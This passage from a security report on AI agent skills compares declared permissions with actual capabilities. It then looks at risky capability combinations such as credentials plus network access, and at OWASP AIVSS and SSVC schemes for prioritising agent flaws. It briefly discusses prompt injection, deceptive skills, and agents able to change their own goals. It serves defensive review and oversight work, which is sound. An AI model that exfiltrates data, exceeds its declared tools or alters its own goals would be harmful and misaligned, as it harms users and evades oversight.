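| Leaves something out | 300 | 39% |
| Includes something extra | 147 | 19% |
| Does both | 157 | 20% |

457 lists (59 percent) understated what the skill could do, most often by leaving out shell commands or network access. In test runs, 91 of the 770 skills used a capability that the researchers could check against the list, and 54 of those used one that the list left out. The comparison excludes access to credentials and environment settings, which are probably what a reviewer most wants to know about, because the format has no proper way to declare them.

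The 59 percent figure may make authors look more careless than they are. Because the field grants advance approval, an author who lists few tools leaves more of the user's confirmation prompts in place. That is cautious, though it gives a reviewer an incomplete picture. The 304 lists with extra entries loosen control by removing prompts for tools the skill doesn't seem to need.

Android apps and browser extensions usually asked for too many permissions instead. Those systems enforced permissions, so an app that asked for too few wouldn't work. A skill still works when its list is incomplete, so its author may never notice the omission. Encouraging more authors to fill in the field might not help. ClawHub's authors did so almost twice as often as those on skillsmp (17.7 against 9.9 percent), but 88 percent of their lists were understated, compared with 31 percent on skillsmp.

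Even a complete and honest list would leave a gap, because permission to use the shell covers almost anything the user's account can do, and an author can't know what a particular user's credentials give access to. The effective limits have to come from the operating system and from the software that runs the agent, which controls which tools the model may call.

### Reviewing combinations of capabilities

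Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces work out each skill's capabilities from its files instead. An assessor would sign a profile of those capabilities and tie it to one version of the skill, so that others could check who made the profile and what it covers. Reviewers would then prioritize skills with dangerous combinations of capabilities. In the sample, 397 listings had access to both credentials and the network, and 628 had the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

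Looking at combinations is sensible because reviewers can use them to decide what to check, which they can't do with a total of weighted points. For credentials combined with network access, a reviewer would check what the credential permits and where the data goes.

The researchers consider these groups small enough to read by hand, which is true of their sample. But if the same shares held for the 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' data, about 4,200 would have the first combination and 6,700 the trifecta. The review would also miss some dangerous skills, such as a clean-up tool that can delete every local file but never goes online. Nobody has tested the proposal, so we don't know how many harmful skills it would find or how much time reviewers would spend on ordinary email assistants.

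### When limiting the agent works better than fixing the flaw

OWASP gives similar advice for agents with a known flaw. If the AIVSS score is far above the flaw's own severity, the organisation should limit the agent by reducing its autonomy, restricting its tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight. OWASP warns that patching alone won't lower the score much.

The assistant that gives inaccurate answers has a base score of 2.1 and an AIVSS score of 7.1. If its developer makes the attack harder and the base score falls to 1.0, the AIVSS score falls only to 6.7. If the developer instead leaves the flaw alone but clears the memory after each session, has a person approve every action, and stops the assistant from changing its own goal, the factor sum drops from 6.5 to 4.5 and the AIVSS score to 5.5. Restricting tools would not help because this assistant has none, so a reviewer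 should look at the ten factor ratings before choosing a remedy.

The advice makes most sense for prompt injection, which has no complete fix. A developer can fix an ordinary bug completely, and then there is nothing left to score. For severe flaws, the patch should come first. For example, when a compromised library takes over the host, the base score is already 9.3 and the agent adds only 0.4.

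OWASP also recommends that a committee classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk before release, with deeper review for the higher classes. It advises organisations to reassess an agent whenever its risk may have changed, but Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, doubts that many can do this often enough. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had 555 stable releases between January and mid-July 2026, and if 3 in 100 changed the risk, a team would have to rescore the same flaw more than 15 times. The objection is fair, although Westcott works for a company that sells monitoring as an alternative.

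### SSVC, an action without a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. An assessor answers a few questions about a flaw, and each set of answers leads to an action. In the version used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the assessor considers five factors, including whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and how it could affect public well-being. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* lists four outcomes, from "Track" to "Act", which means fixing the flaw as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders.

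OWASP is working on a version for agents, to be used alongside AIVSS scores. A draft is on a test site run by CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws. CERT/CC's *AIVSS* covers how far exploitation has gone, how autonomous the agent is, and how much damage a compromise could do to the organisation. The levels of autonomy include a "copilot", which works under close human oversight and can't run code; a "specialist", which acts independently within one area; and a "prime mover", which can direct other systems and change its own logic.

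| Agent | Possible impact | No known exploit | Public exploit | Active attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Contained | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot | Significant | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot | Critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Specialist | Contained | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Specialist | Significant | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
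| Specialist | Critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover | Contained | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover | Significant | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover | Critical | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

"Scheduled" means the fix can wait for regular maintenance, and "out-of-cycle" means it must be made sooner. If the inaccurate assistant counts as a copilot with contained impact, a published exploit leads to "scheduled", which seems more reasonable than a "high" score of 7.1. A manager who disagrees can point to the row and argue for a different action, which is much harder with a formula.

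The draft doesn't account for how severe the flaw is, though. Every flaw in a prime mover with critical impact calls for immediate action, even a trivial one that nobody has exploited. The draft therefore wouldn't help a team that runs such an agent decide which flaws to fix first.

The work is also far from finished. ahouseholder (2025), a contributor to CERT/CC's SSVC project, opened the proposal in November 2025 as *AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft* and marked it as work in progress in January 2026. The introduction on the test site reads "TODO WRITE ME". The draft splits the twelve factors that determine the agent's level into three groups, because a single table would need more than 530,000 rows. In *Changes to Agentic Impact Level component decision tables*, ahouseholder plans to cut the factors to ten, add one for the right to run code, and drop opacity. Whether access to critical systems should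 be a new factor or is the same as the existing question about impact is still undecided.

Other tools use the SSVC name for different methods. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, for example, sorts flaws first by whether an assessor has confirmed that the agent has a related risk factor, and then by CVSS severity. A medium flaw with a confirmed factor therefore ranks above a critical flaw that nobody has assessed, which could delay urgent work.

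None of these trees includes a question about the author's intent, because they all start from a flaw in software that somebody wants to keep. In a tree for skills, the first question would need to be whether a person has confirmed that the skill deceives its users. If so, the skill should be removed, and the questions about autonomy and impact matter only for working out what it may already have done.
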